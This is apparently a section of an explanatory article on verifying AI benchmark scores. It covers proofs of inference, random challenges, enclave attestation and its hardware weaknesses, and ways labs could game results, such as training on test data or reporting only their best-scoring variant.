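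Full proofs are too expensive for a provider to produce for every reply. South and colleagues suggest answering immediately and proving a reply later, only if a customer asks. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one reply in 1,000 would increase the provider's computing costs by 7% to 9.5%, and proving one in 100 would nearly double them. If the provider uses a different model for 1% of its replies, 299 random challenges will probably include one of those replies, as with the test queries earlier. The provider can't prove that reply unless the committed model could also have produced it.

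Random challenges fix the weakness that defeats tests based on answers alone, because the provider has to answer before it knows which replies it will need to prove. The challenges must cover both leaderboard tests and customers' requests, and both sets of proofs must refer to the same hash.

### Contaminated data and broken chips

A proof that the committed weights produced the correct answers is valid even if the lab trained the model on the test questions. Researchers are also working on proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but for a challenge of only 512 tokens. To show that a benchmark was absent from the training data, a lab would have to account for all of that data, which for a large model means trillions of tokens. It is far simpler for the lab to publish a dated hash of the weights before anyone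 writes the questions, so that the model can't have memorized them.

Unlike cryptographic proofs, enclaves depend on the hardware for their security. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves by observing side effects such as timing, interfering with the processor and manipulating memory addresses. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could sign a false score for any model. According to noze, Nvidia itself says the H100's protection does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks". This matters because a lab that runs the test in its own data centre has a motive to cheat and unlimited physical access to the machine. Running the test on a machine in a third party's building would be safer.

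Readers can also reject attestations from firmware with a known flaw, since the measurement identifies the firmware. The operator could repeat the test on hardware from several vendors, so that a forger would have to break every vendor's hardware to produce matching false scores. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that breaking any one enclave would then be enough to leak the weights or the questions.

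### Proving only the best run

Neither an attestation nor a proof corrects for the luck in picking the best of many variants. A lab that tests 27 variants can publish a valid proof for the highest-scoring one and delete the other 26 results. Readers would then know which weights produced the score, but not that the lab had tested 26 other variants.

Attestation can help expose selective reporting if the auditor keeps the questions secret. The lab can't start a run until the auditor loads the questions into the enclave, so the auditor can count the runs. The enclave can also be set to publish every score before the lab sees it. If the lab has registered a hash of each variant beforehand, readers can check the log for missing scores. If the questions are public, however, the lab can run all 27 variants on its own machines, register only the best one, and then produce a valid attestation for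 a single run.
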